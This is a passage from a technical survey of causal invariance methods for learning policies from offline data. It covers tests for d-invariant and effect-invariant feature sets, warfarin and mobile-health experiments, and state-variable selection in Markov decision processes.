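The analyst also needs the behaviour policy. If it is unknown, the analyst can estimate it on one part of the data and run the test on the rest, and the guarantee still holds if the estimate is accurate enough. But the model assumes that the doctors acted only on recorded features. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies bandits with both unmeasured confounding and differences between domains.

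### Choosing the test policy

In principle, any policy that uses only $S$ can serve as the test policy. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a set that is invariant under one such policy is invariant under all of them. But some policies make violations of invariance much easier to detect.

Their test regresses the reward on $X_S$ in the pooled sample, then uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which is based on ranks, to check whether the residuals are higher in some environments than in others. Consider how it handles the bad set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ with data from hospitals with $g = 1$ and $g = -1$:

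- **Toss a coin.** The two treatments have opposite effects, so the expected reward is 0 for every patient in both hospitals. The test finds no difference.
- **Always take action 0.** The marker's weight is 1/2 in one hospital and −1/2 in the other. The pooled weight is 0, and the residuals have the same distribution in both hospitals. The test again finds no difference.
- **Take action 0 when the marker is positive.** The mean residual is 0.56 in one hospital and −0.56 in the other, so the test can detect the violation.

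Saengkyongam and colleagues offer two ways to choose the policy for the test. The quick one tests each constant action separately and corrects for the number of actions, which avoids the cancellation that the coin toss causes. The slower one searches half the data for the policy that gives the smallest p-value, then runs the test on the other half. The split is essential because searching and testing on the same data would lead to false rejections. In this example, only the slower method could find the third policy, although a test that compares regression weights would catch the violation without that policy.

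### From accepted sets to a policy

The full algorithm has four steps:

1. For each set of features $S$, choose a test policy and resample the records from each environment to match it.
2. Test whether the reward depends on $X_S$ in the same way in every environment.
3. For each accepted set, return to the original records and estimate the expected reward of each action given $X_S$. The policy for that set takes the action with the highest estimate.
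4. Return the policy with the highest estimated reward, or nothing if the test rejected every set.

Step 3 uses least squares and weights each record by $1/\pi^0(a \mid x)$. Rarely chosen actions get more weight, which makes the weighted data look as if the doctors had chosen all actions equally often. Without these weights, the estimates for $\{X_2\}$ would include the same error of ±0.34 as before.

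Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest screening the features first or using a greedy search to avoid testing every set. The greedy search adds or removes one feature at a time. It moves to the accepted neighbouring set with the highest estimated reward, or to the neighbouring set with the largest p-value if the test rejects them all.

A weak test is more dangerous here than in ICP. When ICP wrongly accepts a set, the error can only remove features from its output. This algorithm picks the accepted set with the highest estimated reward, and sets with unstable features often have the highest estimates. If every training hospital had $g$ close to 1, the test would probably accept $\{X_1, X_2\}$, and the algorithm would choose it for its higher estimated reward (0.98 against 0.80). The level $\alpha$ does not limit how often the final policy uses an unstable feature, because it only limits how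 often the test rejects a valid set.

An analyst who wants to know what affects the reward can instead take the intersection of the accepted sets. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this intersection contains only ancestors of the reward with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided some d-invariant set exists. This procedure is ICP with resampled data, and it allows for hidden variables.

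### What the policy guarantees

Suppose the learner knows which sets are d-invariant and finds the policy with the highest reward in the training environments among all policies based on such sets. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove two results about this policy.

First, in every environment, including new ones, the invariant policy earns at least as much as the best fixed action for that environment. If $S$ is d-invariant, the ranking of actions for patients with the same $X_S$ is the same in every environment, so the policy can choose the best action for each group of patients. This cannot be worse than choosing one action for everybody. The policy trained on both features does not have this guarantee, as its reward of −0.21 at $g = -3$ shows.

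This result assumes that a d-invariant set exists and that every combination of feature values can occur in every environment. No d-invariant set exists if the environment changes a hidden cause of the reward, for instance because one hospital's patients are frailer in ways that nobody records. The effect of the action may still be stable in that case, and *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) builds on this weaker condition.

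The second result is that no policy of any kind has a higher worst-case reward. It requires two more assumptions.

**Confounding-removing environments exist.** For every environment in $\mathcal{E}$, there must be another with the same distribution of observed features, but in which the unstable features are unrelated to the hidden variables. For the hospital with $g = 1$, this would be a hospital where the marker still has variance 2 but is pure noise. Using the marker there can't help, so no policy can earn more than 0.80, and the policy trained on both features earns 0.65. The policy based on $X_2$ earns 0.80 in every environment, so no other policy can have a better worst case.

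If every hidden variable directly affects the reward and a d-invariant set exists, there is a single largest one, which consists of all the features except the unstable ones. Without the assumption about hidden variables, there may be no single largest set. In a four-feature example from Saengkyongam and colleagues, the first and fourth features form one d-invariant set and the second and third form another, but no larger set is d-invariant. A policy using one pair may earn more in training while a policy using the other earns more in a new environment, and we cannot tell from the training data which pair to prefer.

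Whether it makes sense to discard the marker depends on the first of these assumptions. If $g$ always lies between 0.5 and 2, no hospital removes the confounding, and the policy trained on both features earns at least 0.87 in every hospital.

To find d-invariant sets from data, the learner must assume faithfulness and that any set invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others. As in prediction, the training data cannot confirm the second assumption, which is most plausible when the training environments differ in many ways.

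### Simulations

Saengkyongam and colleagues first tested how well the policies generalise when the invariant set is known. Their simulations resemble the example above, with three actions and randomly drawn coefficients. The environments also shift the mean of $X_2$, so $\{X_2\}$ is the only invariant set. The researchers trained one policy on $X_2$ and another on both features, using 10,000 records from either two or six environments.

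They then tested each policy in many new environments and measured its regret, which is how much less it earned than the best policy for that environment. The worst regret of the policy based on $X_2$ stayed bounded. The other policy's regret had no such bound and could be large in environments far from the training ones.

The second simulation tested whether the method can find the invariant set when the behaviour policy uses both features. The researchers ran it 500 times at each of five sample sizes from 1,000 to 81,000 records. The test usually accepted $\{X_2\}$ at every size, and it accepted the other three sets less often as the sample grew. Spreading the same number of records over more environments increased the test's power.

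These results support the theory, but the data were constructed to meet its assumptions. The method may also need a lot of data, given the sample sizes used for a problem with only two features and four sets to test.

### Warfarin dosing

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. Saengkyongam and colleagues used a dataset that records the optimal dose for each of about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents, along with demographic, clinical and genetic information.

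The patients and their optimal doses are real, but the treatment decisions are simulated. The researchers divided the doses into low, medium and high, and defined the reward by how close the chosen category's median dose was to the patient's optimal dose. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign needed to give smaller distances a higher reward.) A behaviour policy chose doses at random, favouring those close to the dose predicted from the patient's body mass index. The learner saw only the reward for the chosen dose.

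The data do not record which continent each group came from, so the researchers sorted the 21 groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients. They also kept only the ten features that best predicted the optimal dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic. This selection gave the learner some help by using the optimal doses, which are unknown in practice.

They compared three methods, training on three clusters and testing on the fourth:

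- **Invariant:** take the 20 sets with the highest p-values, then keep the three with the highest estimated reward.
- **Predictive:** keep the three sets with the highest estimated reward, without testing for invariance.
- **All features:** train one policy on everything.

All three performed about the same on every test cluster, so requiring invariance neither helped nor hurt. Saengkyongam and colleagues conclude that the clusters may not differ much in ways that matter. We would also expect this from the result about pooling if the ten features capture most of what is relevant.

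The intersection of the sets accepted at the 5% level was empty, but the accepted sets did yield a defining set consisting of race and the gene VKORC1. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is an ancestor of the reward. The gene is the more convincing candidate. Because the researchers built the environments from racial composition, a patient's race partly reveals the environment and could appear in the accepted sets for that reason alone.

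The researchers then altered the data to create a setting where invariance should matter. They removed the two genetic features, making them hidden variables, and added an artificial feature computed from them. The strength of its relation to the genes differed between clusters, like $g$ in the example. The simulated behaviour policy used both this feature and body mass index.

This time the invariant method earned higher rewards than the other two on most test clusters. It performed nearly as well as an ideal version that was set up to exclude the artificial feature, except on one cluster, where it failed to exclude that feature. The three training clusters may have differed too little for the test to detect the feature's effect. An algorithm that favours high rewards can be expected to fail this way when its test is weak.

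To separate invariance from predictive strength, the researchers also grouped the sets by how well their policies did in training. Within these groups, policies from sets with higher p-values tended to do better on the test cluster, so the p-value carried information about generalisation that training performance did not. However, the researchers had designed the shift to fit their theory, and the unaltered data gave no evidence that real patient populations differ in this way.

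### Keeping features that vary

Discarding every unstable feature hurts performance when shifts are small or the learner can adapt. One alternative is to bound the shifts. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) fit structural equations to different parts of the data, such as different cities, and use the spread of the coefficients as bounds. They then search for the policy with the best worst-case reward within those bounds.

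Many other robust methods protect against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Avery and colleagues argue that this makes them too cautious, because the distributions can include impossible cases such as negative ages. In their experiments, bounding the equations gave more accurate estimates of worst-case reward. But the analyst has to know the direct causes of every variable whose equation is uncertain, which is a strong requirement when some causes are hidden.

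Another option is to learn the stable part of the reward from old data and the rest after deployment. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, do this for rewards that are linear in $p$ features of the context and action, with coefficients that change over time. They split the feature space into two uncorrelated parts, one where the coefficients are constant and another, of dimension $p_{\text{res}}$, where they vary. Historical data determine the constant coefficients, so the learner has to explore only the varying part.

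With enough historical data, the upper bound on total regret over $T$ rounds falls from the order of $p\sqrt{T}$ to $p_{\text{res}}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If only three of ten dimensions vary ($p = 10$, $p_{\text{res}} = 3$), the bound shrinks by about 70%. This result requires that the historical policy explored every direction well and that the varying coefficients stay roughly constant while the learner adapts.

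The blood marker example fits this approach. The coefficient on $X_2$ is 1 in every hospital, while the coefficient on the marker, $X_1$, is $g/(1+g^2)$. A learner deployed at the hospital with $g = -1$ can base its actions on $X_2$ from the first patient and get an average reward of 0.80. Once it has learned that the marker's coefficient there is −1/2, it can raise that average to 0.98.

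## Policies when only the effect of the action is stable

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the options compare for a patient, but not how well the patient will do overall. Suppose one type of patient scores 6 for recovery with a treatment and 4 without it at one hospital. At another hospital, where patients are frailer in ways nobody records, the scores are 3 and 1. There is no d-invariant set, but the treatment adds 2 points at both hospitals, so the same decision is right at both. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, by Saengkyongam, Pfister, Klasnja, Murphy and Peters, shows how to learn policies from this weaker kind of stability.

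### Effect-invariant sets

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference an action makes among cases with the same features. For a set of features $S$ and a reference action 0, it is

$$\tau_e^S(x,a) = E_a^e[R \mid X_S = x] - E_0^e[R \mid X_S = x],$$

where $E_a^e$ is the average in environment $e$ if everyone receives action $a$. The set $S$ is **effect-invariant** if $\tau_e^S$ is the same function in every environment. This is equivalent to splitting the expected reward into two parts:

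$$E_a^e[R \mid X_S = x] = \psi(x,a) + \nu(x,e), \qquad \psi(x,0) = 0.$$

Here $\psi$ is the effect of the action, and $\nu$ is the baseline, the expected reward under action 0. The baseline can vary between environments in any way, as long as it does not depend on the action. Every d-invariant set is also effect-invariant, because it keeps the expected reward of each action the same across environments.

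Hidden variables that only shift the baseline do not make the effect of the action vary across environments. A hidden variable that changes the effect still leaves it stable if the variable has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the observed features that change the effect. For example, if frail patients benefit less from the treatment, and hospitals differ in how many frail patients they have, the effect will generally differ between hospitals.

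Effect-invariance also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. A drug that halves the risk of death lowers it by 15 percentage points where the risk is 30%, and by 5 where it is 10%. Its effect is not invariant when measured as a difference in risk, although giving the drug is the better choice in both places. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) requires only that one rule for choosing actions be optimal in all training environments. That condition is weaker, but it is not enough for the guarantees below. For example, comparing policies that use different sets of features requires knowing the sizes of the effects.

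### An example where every set fails the full test

The paper illustrates the idea with two environments, $e = 1$ and $e = -1$:

$$U = \varepsilon_U, \quad X = eU + \varepsilon_X, \quad A = \mathbf{1}(1 + X + \varepsilon_A > 0), \quad R = 2e + X + U + A(1+X) + \varepsilon_R.$$

$U$ is hidden and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The environment shifts the reward directly through the term $2e$, and it also reverses the relation between $X$ and $U$. Since the mean of $U$ given $X = x$ is $ex/2$, the expected rewards are:

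| Environment | Action 0 | Action 1 | Effect of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$ | $2 + 1.5x$ | $3 + 2.5x$ | $1 + x$ |
| $e = -1$ | $-2 + 0.5x$ | $-1 + 1.5x$ | $1 + x$ |

Neither $\{X\}$ nor the empty set is fully invariant, so a method that needs a d-invariant set would return nothing. On a simulated sample, Method II gave a p-value of 0.01 for the full invariance of $\{X\}$, while a test of effect-invariance gave 0.64.

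The best policy based on $X$ takes action 1 whenever $x$ is above −1. In both environments, this policy earns 1.20 more on average than always taking action 0, and always taking action 1 earns 1.00 more than always taking action 0.

### Testing for a stable linear effect

If the effect is linear in the features, the analyst can test whether its coefficients differ between environments. The paper's Wald test has four steps for a choice between two actions:

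1. **Centre the action.** Pick any policy $\tilde\pi$ that uses only the features in $S$, such as a coin toss, and replace $a$ with $a - \tilde\pi(1 \mid x_S)$.
2. **Weight the records.** Give each record the weight $\tilde\pi(a \mid x_S)/\pi^0(a \mid x)$, where $\pi^0$ is the behaviour policy.
3. **Fit a weighted regression.** With a constant included in both $x$ and $x_S$, the model is
$$R \approx \alpha_e^\top x + \big(a - \tilde\pi(1 \mid x_S)\big)\,(\beta + B_e)^\top x_S .$$
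4. **Test whether every $B_e$ is zero.** Stack the estimates into a vector $\hat B$ and compare $n\hat B^\top \hat V^{-1}\hat B$ with a chi-squared distribution, where $\hat V$ is a robust estimate of the covariance of $\sqrt{n}\,\hat B$.

The baseline $\alpha_e^\top x$ can be wrong without invalidating the test. After weighting, the actions are distributed as if $\tilde\pi$ had chosen them, so the centred action averages zero for every combination of features. The centred action is therefore uncorrelated with any error in the baseline, so the error can't bias the estimated effect. According to the paper, simply weighting by $1/\pi^0$ may give a test with the wrong level.

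The weights resemble those used for off-policy resampling, but this test keeps all the records. In the example, the behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability 0.84 at $x = 0$. If $\tilde\pi$ picks each action with probability 0.5, records with $x = 0$ get a weight of 0.59 for action 1 and 3.15 for action 0. Since $\{X\}$ contains every feature the behaviour policy used, the analyst could also set $\tilde\pi = \pi^0$, which makes all the weights 1.

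The paper omits the inverse of $\hat V$ from the printed test statistic. It also gives $\ell(1+|S|)$ degrees of freedom for $\ell$ environments, but because the model includes a common effect $\beta$, one environment has to serve as the reference, which leaves $(\ell-1)(1+|S|)$.

### Testing for a stable nonlinear effect

For curved effects, the paper constructs a pseudo-outcome for each record, a noisy estimate of the effect of action 1:

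$$O = \hat\mu_e(x,1) - \hat\mu_e(x,0) + \frac{\mathbf{1}(a=1)\,(r - \hat\mu_e(x,1))}{\hat\pi(1 \mid x)} - \frac{\mathbf{1}(a=0)\,(r - \hat\mu_e(x,0))}{1-\hat\pi(1 \mid x)} .$$

Here $\hat\mu_e$ predicts the reward in environment $e$, and $\hat\pi$ is a model of the behaviour policy. Suppose the predicted rewards are 3 with treatment and 1 without, and the doctors treat such patients with probability 0.8. A treated patient whose reward is 4 then has a pseudo-outcome of $2 + 1/0.8 = 3.25$.

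The mean of $O$ given $X_S$ equals the CATE if either $\hat\mu_e$ or $\hat\pi$ is correct, so the approach is called doubly robust. The analyst fits both models on one part of the data, computes $O$ on the rest, and tests whether the mean of $O$ given $X_S$ differs between environments, for example with the generalised covariance measure.

In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 records, two environments and a known behaviour policy, the doubly robust test kept its 5% level throughout. The Wald test did too, except when the effect was nonlinear. When the effect was linear, the Wald test rejected unstable sets more often than the doubly robust test, though only slightly more often if the baseline was nonlinear.

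*Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) presents another doubly robust test of the same hypothesis. In simulations with 100 features and two sites, the test detected a difference in effects in 79% of samples of size 500 and in all samples of size 2,000. When the effects were equal, it rejected the hypothesis in 8% to 10% of samples, somewhat above the nominal 5%. With hidden confounding at one type of site, it almost always rejected the hypothesis at a sample size of 2,000, even though the effects were equal. A rejection in observational data can therefore mean that the effect varies, that there is confounding, or both.

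They also applied the test to a trial that randomly assigned aspirin to stroke patients, using data on 18,189 patients in 31 countries. The baseline varied widely, with 32% to 80% of patients dead or dependent after six months, depending on the country. It is less clear whether the effect of aspirin varied. The analysis used estimated probabilities of a patient being in a given country and treatment group, and excluded those below a cutoff. The p-value was 0.046 with a cutoff of 0.05 and 0.706 with a cutoff of 0.10. The probabilities can be tiny for small countries or rare types of patient, and the stricter cutoff stops a few such patients from dominating the result. But it also reduced the effective sample from 15,805 to 9,349, so the higher p-value is only weak evidence that the effect is stable.

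### Data from adaptive algorithms

The tests for effect-invariance assume that the behaviour policy does not depend on earlier outcomes. Algorithms that learn during a study break this assumption. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes bandit algorithms that pool data across people to update their policies, so one person's early rewards can influence another's later treatment.

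When an algorithm chooses treatments based on earlier results, the records are no longer independent. If a treatment does badly at first, the algorithm may use it less and collect little data that could correct the early estimate. Even with correct weights, the estimates may not follow the normal distribution that the Wald test relies on. The paper leaves tests for adaptive data to future work. Its guarantees for the resulting policy allow adaptive data because they assume the effect-invariant sets are known.

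### Choosing a policy without rewards from the new environment

In zero-shot generalisation, the learner has the features of cases in the new environment but not their rewards. For each accepted set, it estimates the CATE from the pooled training data and builds a policy that takes the action with the largest effect. It then averages each policy's estimated gain over the cases in the new environment and keeps the policy with the highest average.

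In the example, the empty set is also effect-invariant, because $X$ averages zero in both environments. If $X$ has the same distribution in the new environment, the learner picks $\{X\}$, which has a gain of 1.20 compared with 1.00 for the empty set.

The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- At least one set of features is effect-invariant in all environments.
- Any set that is effect-invariant in training remains so in the new environment and in any other with the same distribution of features.
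- The behaviour policy used only recorded features and gave every action a positive probability.
- Every combination of feature values can occur in every environment.

With unlimited data, the chosen policy then gets at least as much reward in the new environment as the best fixed action, for the same reason as with d-invariant sets.

The paper also proves a worst-case result. It measures a policy by its smallest gain over the reference action,

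$$V(\pi) = \inf_e \big( E^{\pi,e}[R] - E_0^e[R] \big),$$

across all environments with the same distribution of features as the new one. Measuring the gain makes sense because no policy can change the baseline.

No other policy has a higher $V$ if there is also an **adversarial environment**. This is an environment under consideration where the best action given some effect-invariant set is as good as the best action given all the features. Confounding-removing environments play the same role for d-invariant sets.

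*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) points out that, without a restriction on how outcomes vary across sites, outcomes at a site outside the range of the source sites could be anything. In its model, known site variables, such as the interest rate on a loan, shift the expected outcome of each action by a fixed amount. The effect is invariant if the shift is the same for both actions. Otherwise, the effect changes between sites, but an analyst can still predict it for a new site if the source sites vary in the right ways.

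### Adding a few rewards from the new environment

In few-shot generalisation, the learner also has a small number of rewards from the new environment. It can use features whose effects vary, because it can estimate those effects in the new environment. The training data still help, because they determine what the action's effect must average to for each value of $X_S$.

The paper assumes that the effect is the sum of a part that depends on $X_S$ and a part that depends on the remaining features, $X_N$. In a linear model with two actions, this gives

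$$\tau_{\text{new}}(x) = \tau^S(x_S) + \theta^\top\big(x_N - E[X_N \mid X_S = x_S]\big).$$

The training data supply $\tau^S$, so the new data are needed only to estimate $\theta$ and the conditional mean of $X_N$. The term in brackets averages to zero for each value of $x_S$, so adding it doesn't change the average effect learned in training.

In the earlier example, the blood marker $X_1$ averages zero whatever the value of $X_2$, so the benefit of action 0 over action 1 averages $2X_2$ at every hospital. A new hospital therefore has to learn only the coefficient on the marker. At the hospital where $g = -1$, the full effect is $2X_2 - X_1$. We expect learning the coefficient to take fewer records than learning the whole effect, but the paper's experiments do not test the few-shot method.

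### A mobile health study

The paper's real data come from HeartSteps, an app that encourages sedentary adults to be more active. Researchers have been developing it for about a decade, according to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (2026). The first trial lasted 42 days and included 37 adults with wrist-worn activity trackers. Up to five times a day, the app randomly decided whether to suggest a short walk, unless the person was unavailable. The tests apply to this trial because, unlike later versions, it did not use an adaptive algorithm.

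The researchers treated each person as an environment. They excluded those who never interacted with the app, which left 27 people with an average of 160 decisions each. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after a decision. Four features could change the effect of a suggestion: time of day, location, recent engagement with the app, and how much the person's step count at that time had varied over the past week.

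Every set of these features failed the test of full invariance at the 5% level. Five sets passed the Wald test of effect-invariance:

| Features | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

All sets that included engagement with the app had p-values close to zero, so the effect given engagement seems to differ between people. The evidence that the other effects are stable is weaker. With 27 environments, even a set with one feature has 52 interaction coefficients to estimate from about 4,300 decisions, so the test could easily have missed modest differences. The researchers also ignored any dependence over time beyond the time of day.

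To test whether effect-invariance helps with new people, the researchers left out one person at a time and trained policies on the other 26. Because the trial was over, they evaluated these policies by simulation. They fitted a linear model to the left-out person's data and used it to simulate rewards for 1,000 decisions, drawing the features and noise from that person's records.

The effect-invariant policy did slightly better on average than a random policy and a policy using all four features. It beat the four-feature policy for 17 of the 27 people, and the p-value for that comparison was 0.008. A two-sided test on the count alone gives 0.25, so the low p-value must come from the wins being larger than the losses. The p-value of 0.008 probably overstates the evidence, because any two of the 27 training sets share 25 people. The simulated rewards also follow the kind of linear model that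 the Wald test assumes. The study is a reasonable demonstration of the method, but it does not establish that people would walk more.

### When the behaviour policy used hidden information

The methods above require that the behaviour policy chose actions using only recorded features. Random assignment ensures this in HeartSteps. For observational data, other researchers have used differences between environments to estimate effects under other assumptions.

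*Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) presents a method for selecting features to adjust for. The method relies on either the rule for choosing treatments or the outcome mechanism being stable. In experiments where neither was stable, the method often selected no features and did little better than a trivial baseline.

Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, turn changes in the outcome mechanism into a source of information. They assume that the treatment has the same linear effect in every environment, while the baseline can differ. Suppose two hospitals choose doses $d$ using a hidden measure of illness $H$, and the reward is $\beta d + \lambda_e H$ plus noise. If $H$ and $d$ are related in the same way at both hospitals, the difference between their average rewards at a given dose is

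$$C(d) = (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,E[H \mid d].$$

The effect $\beta d$ cancels, so the difference shows how illness varies with dose. Regressing the reward on the dose while adjusting for $C(d)$ and the hospital then recovers $\beta$.

This works only if different doses can have the same value of $C(d)$. If sicker patients always get higher doses, $C(d)$ determines the dose, leaving no variation to estimate $\beta$ from. An analyst can check the data for this variation. But the method also requires the differences between environments to capture all the confounding that varies with the dose, and observational data alone cannot confirm that.

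Schur and colleagues tested the method on 160,158 records from a video platform, half from its usual recommender system and half from videos shown at random. They estimated how six video attributes relate to viewing time and compared the coefficients with those from separate randomised data. The method's average error was 0.019, compared with 0.095 for the next best method. The setting was favourable because one of the two environments was randomised, although the method's input did not identify which one.

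## Selecting state variables in a Markov decision process

In a contextual bandit, a feature matters only if it helps predict the reward of the current action, but in an MDP it can also matter by helping predict rewards many steps later. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) uses ICP to find the state variables that affect present or future rewards. A policy that uses only these variables should keep working in environments where the others behave differently.

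### When two states are equivalent

A state abstraction simplifies a decision problem by merging states or dropping variables. A model-irrelevance abstraction merges two states $x_1$ and $x_2$ only if, for every action $a$,

$$R(x_1,a) = R(x_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G \mid x_1,a) = P(G \mid x_2,a)\ \text{ for every group } G \text{ of merged states.}$$

Here $R(x,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(G \mid x,a)$ is the probability that the next state falls in $G$. A relation between states that satisfies these conditions is a bisimulation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot washing dishes. Two kitchens with the same dishes in the same places are equivalent even if the wallpaper differs, because the wallpaper affects neither the reward nor what happens to the dishes. The second condition compares the probabilities of reaching groups of states rather than exact next states, so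 the wallpaper may also change over time.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to dropping variables. They call a subset of the state variables sufficient if, given the subset and the action, the remaining variables do not help predict the mean reward or the subset's next values. They prove that some optimal policy uses only the sufficient variables. These variables also form an MDP by themselves, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run on them.

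### Block MDPs

In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state $s$, and each observation can come from only one state. In a family of block MDPs, all environments have the same states, transition probabilities and rewards, and differ only in how states appear. Environment $e$ produces the observation $x = q_e(s, \eta)$, where $\eta$ is irrelevant variation such as lighting. An observation that occurs in several environments must come from the same state in all of them.

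The map from observations back to states is then a model-irrelevance abstraction for the whole family of environments. A policy that is optimal on the recovered states is optimal in every environment. If two states could produce the same observation, the current observation would not always be enough to tell them apart, and the agent would have to use its memory of earlier observations.

Learning this map from a few environments is difficult, and it is impossible if a new environment can look completely different. Zhang and colleagues start with a simple case, where the observation is a list of named variables. Some of them make up the state and the rest are irrelevant. The irrelevant variables can have their own dynamics, which may differ between environments.

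### Why the reward's parents are not enough

CartPole is a standard benchmark in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but not to choose an action. If two states have the same cart position and an upright pole, but the pole is swinging left in one and right in the other, the agent has to push in opposite directions. An abstraction that kept only the reward's causal parents, the position and the angle, would merge these states. The agent also needs the velocities of the cart and the pole, which affect later rewards through the position and the angle.

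The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues states that keeping all of the reward's ancestors gives a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment. It assumes that:

- Each observation reveals exactly one state.
- Given the current state and action, the next values of different variables are independent.
- Each environment results from an intervention on a single variable, and that variable is not an ancestor of the reward.

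The proof uses the fact that every parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. The reward depends only on its parents, which are in the set. The next value of each variable in the set depends only on the action and that variable's parents, which are also in the set. Two states with the same values for these variables therefore have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the variables' next values. The result holds in every environment because none of them changes these equations.

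The independence assumption is stronger than the Markov property. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis with a revised account of the method, gives the example of two variables set by the same coin flip at every step. The process is Markov, but the variables' next values are dependent even given the current state.

For example, Ma and colleagues used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, with 47 state variables, to learn doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The table lists how many variables each approach kept and the estimated return of the resulting policy.

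| Approach | Variables kept | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only the immediate reward | 2 | −0.01 |
| Predict the reward and the whole next state | 45 | −1.96 |
| Search for the smallest sufficient set (SEEK) | 3 | 0.31 |
| Use everything | 47 | −2.34 |

Selecting only the variables that predict the immediate reward can miss ones that affect later rewards, while selecting all those that predict any part of the next state keeps some that affect no reward. Ma and colleagues' algorithm, SEEK, avoids both problems in large samples. The returns are estimated from existing records, so they do not show that any of these policies would help patients.

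### Linear MISA

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm for named variables Linear MISA, short for model-irrelevance state abstraction. It works backwards from the reward:

1. Run ICP with the reward as the target and the current state variables and action as candidates.
2. For each state variable found, run ICP again with that variable's next value as the target.
3. Repeat for every newly found variable until no new ones appear.
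4. Return all the state variables found.

If CartPole were linear and ICP made no errors, the first run would find the position and the angle. Running ICP on the next position and the next angle would then add the two velocities.

Each run uses level $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. This keeps the chance of including any non-ancestor at or below $\alpha$. A false inclusion is possible only if at least one variable is not an ancestor, in which case there are at most $n-1$ ancestors and, counting the reward, at most $n$ targets. If ICP returns no false causes for any of these targets, the search selects only ancestors.

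The published pseudocode has a bug. It adds each variable to the result, then skips any variable already in the result, so it never runs ICP on anything except the reward. An implementation should keep a separate list of the targets it has already processed.

Linear MISA also inherits linear ICP's exponential search and its assumption of linearity, which here applies to both the reward and the next state.

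### The three-variable experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a system with three variables:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1^e, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \varepsilon_2^e, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \varepsilon_3^e.$$

The prime marks the next value, and the superscript $e$ indicates that the noise can differ between environments. The paper does not specify the reward, but according to the thesis it is a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This makes $x_3$ irrelevant, though it is correlated with $x_2$. The equations contain no action, so the experiment is about prediction rather than control.

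Linear MISA selected $x_1$ and $x_2$ using three training environments with soft interventions on the noise variables. Zhang and colleagues then fitted one linear predictor to these two variables and another to all three, and tested both in new environments that fixed $x_3$ at various values. The two-variable predictor had no generalisation error, while the three-variable predictor did worse the further $x_3$ moved. Even a tiny weight on an irrelevant variable can cause such errors. With a weight of 0.01, setting $x_3$ to 1,000 changes the prediction by 10.

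This experiment does not test the search for indirect causes. Both relevant variables are parents of the reward, so the first run of ICP can find them, and the faulty pseudocode would give the same answer.

In a harder version, the reward equals $x_3$ plus noise, so its ancestors are $x_3$ and $x_2$. Suppose each training environment changes the noise of a different variable. Running ICP on the reward finds $x_3$. The next run has $x_3'$ as its target, but one of the environments changes $\varepsilon_3$, which is an intervention on that target. With enough data, the test therefore rejects every set, and Linear MISA misses $x_2$. Without that environment, ICP finds $x_2$, because the distribution of $x_2$ differs between the other two environments.

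The same problem arises whenever an intervention on a state variable lasts more than one step. The intervention changes the variable's current value, which helps ICP recognise the variable as a cause. It also changes the equation for the variable's next value, so the environment is invalid when that next value is the target. Anyone using Linear MISA should therefore choose environments separately for each run.

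### What a missing variable costs

Zhang and colleagues bound the damage from an imperfect abstraction $\phi$. Let $Q^\pi(x,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and let $\bar Q^\pi$ be the same quantity in the learned abstract model. Then

$$\big|Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1-\gamma}.$$

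$J_R$ is the model's worst error in predicting the reward. $J_D$ is its worst error in predicting the next abstract state, measured as the average distance probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the policy's value changes with the abstract state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

With errors of 0.01 each, $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $(0.01 + 0.0099)/0.01 = 1.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so an error of 1.99 is small.

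Leaving out a relevant variable is much worse. Suppose an object's next position is its current position plus its velocity, which can be 1 or −1, and the abstraction keeps only the position. From any given position, the object can move to either of two points two units apart, so any single prediction is off by at least 1 in one of the two cases. With $J_D \ge 1$, the bound is at least 99, which barely constrains a return between 0 and 100.

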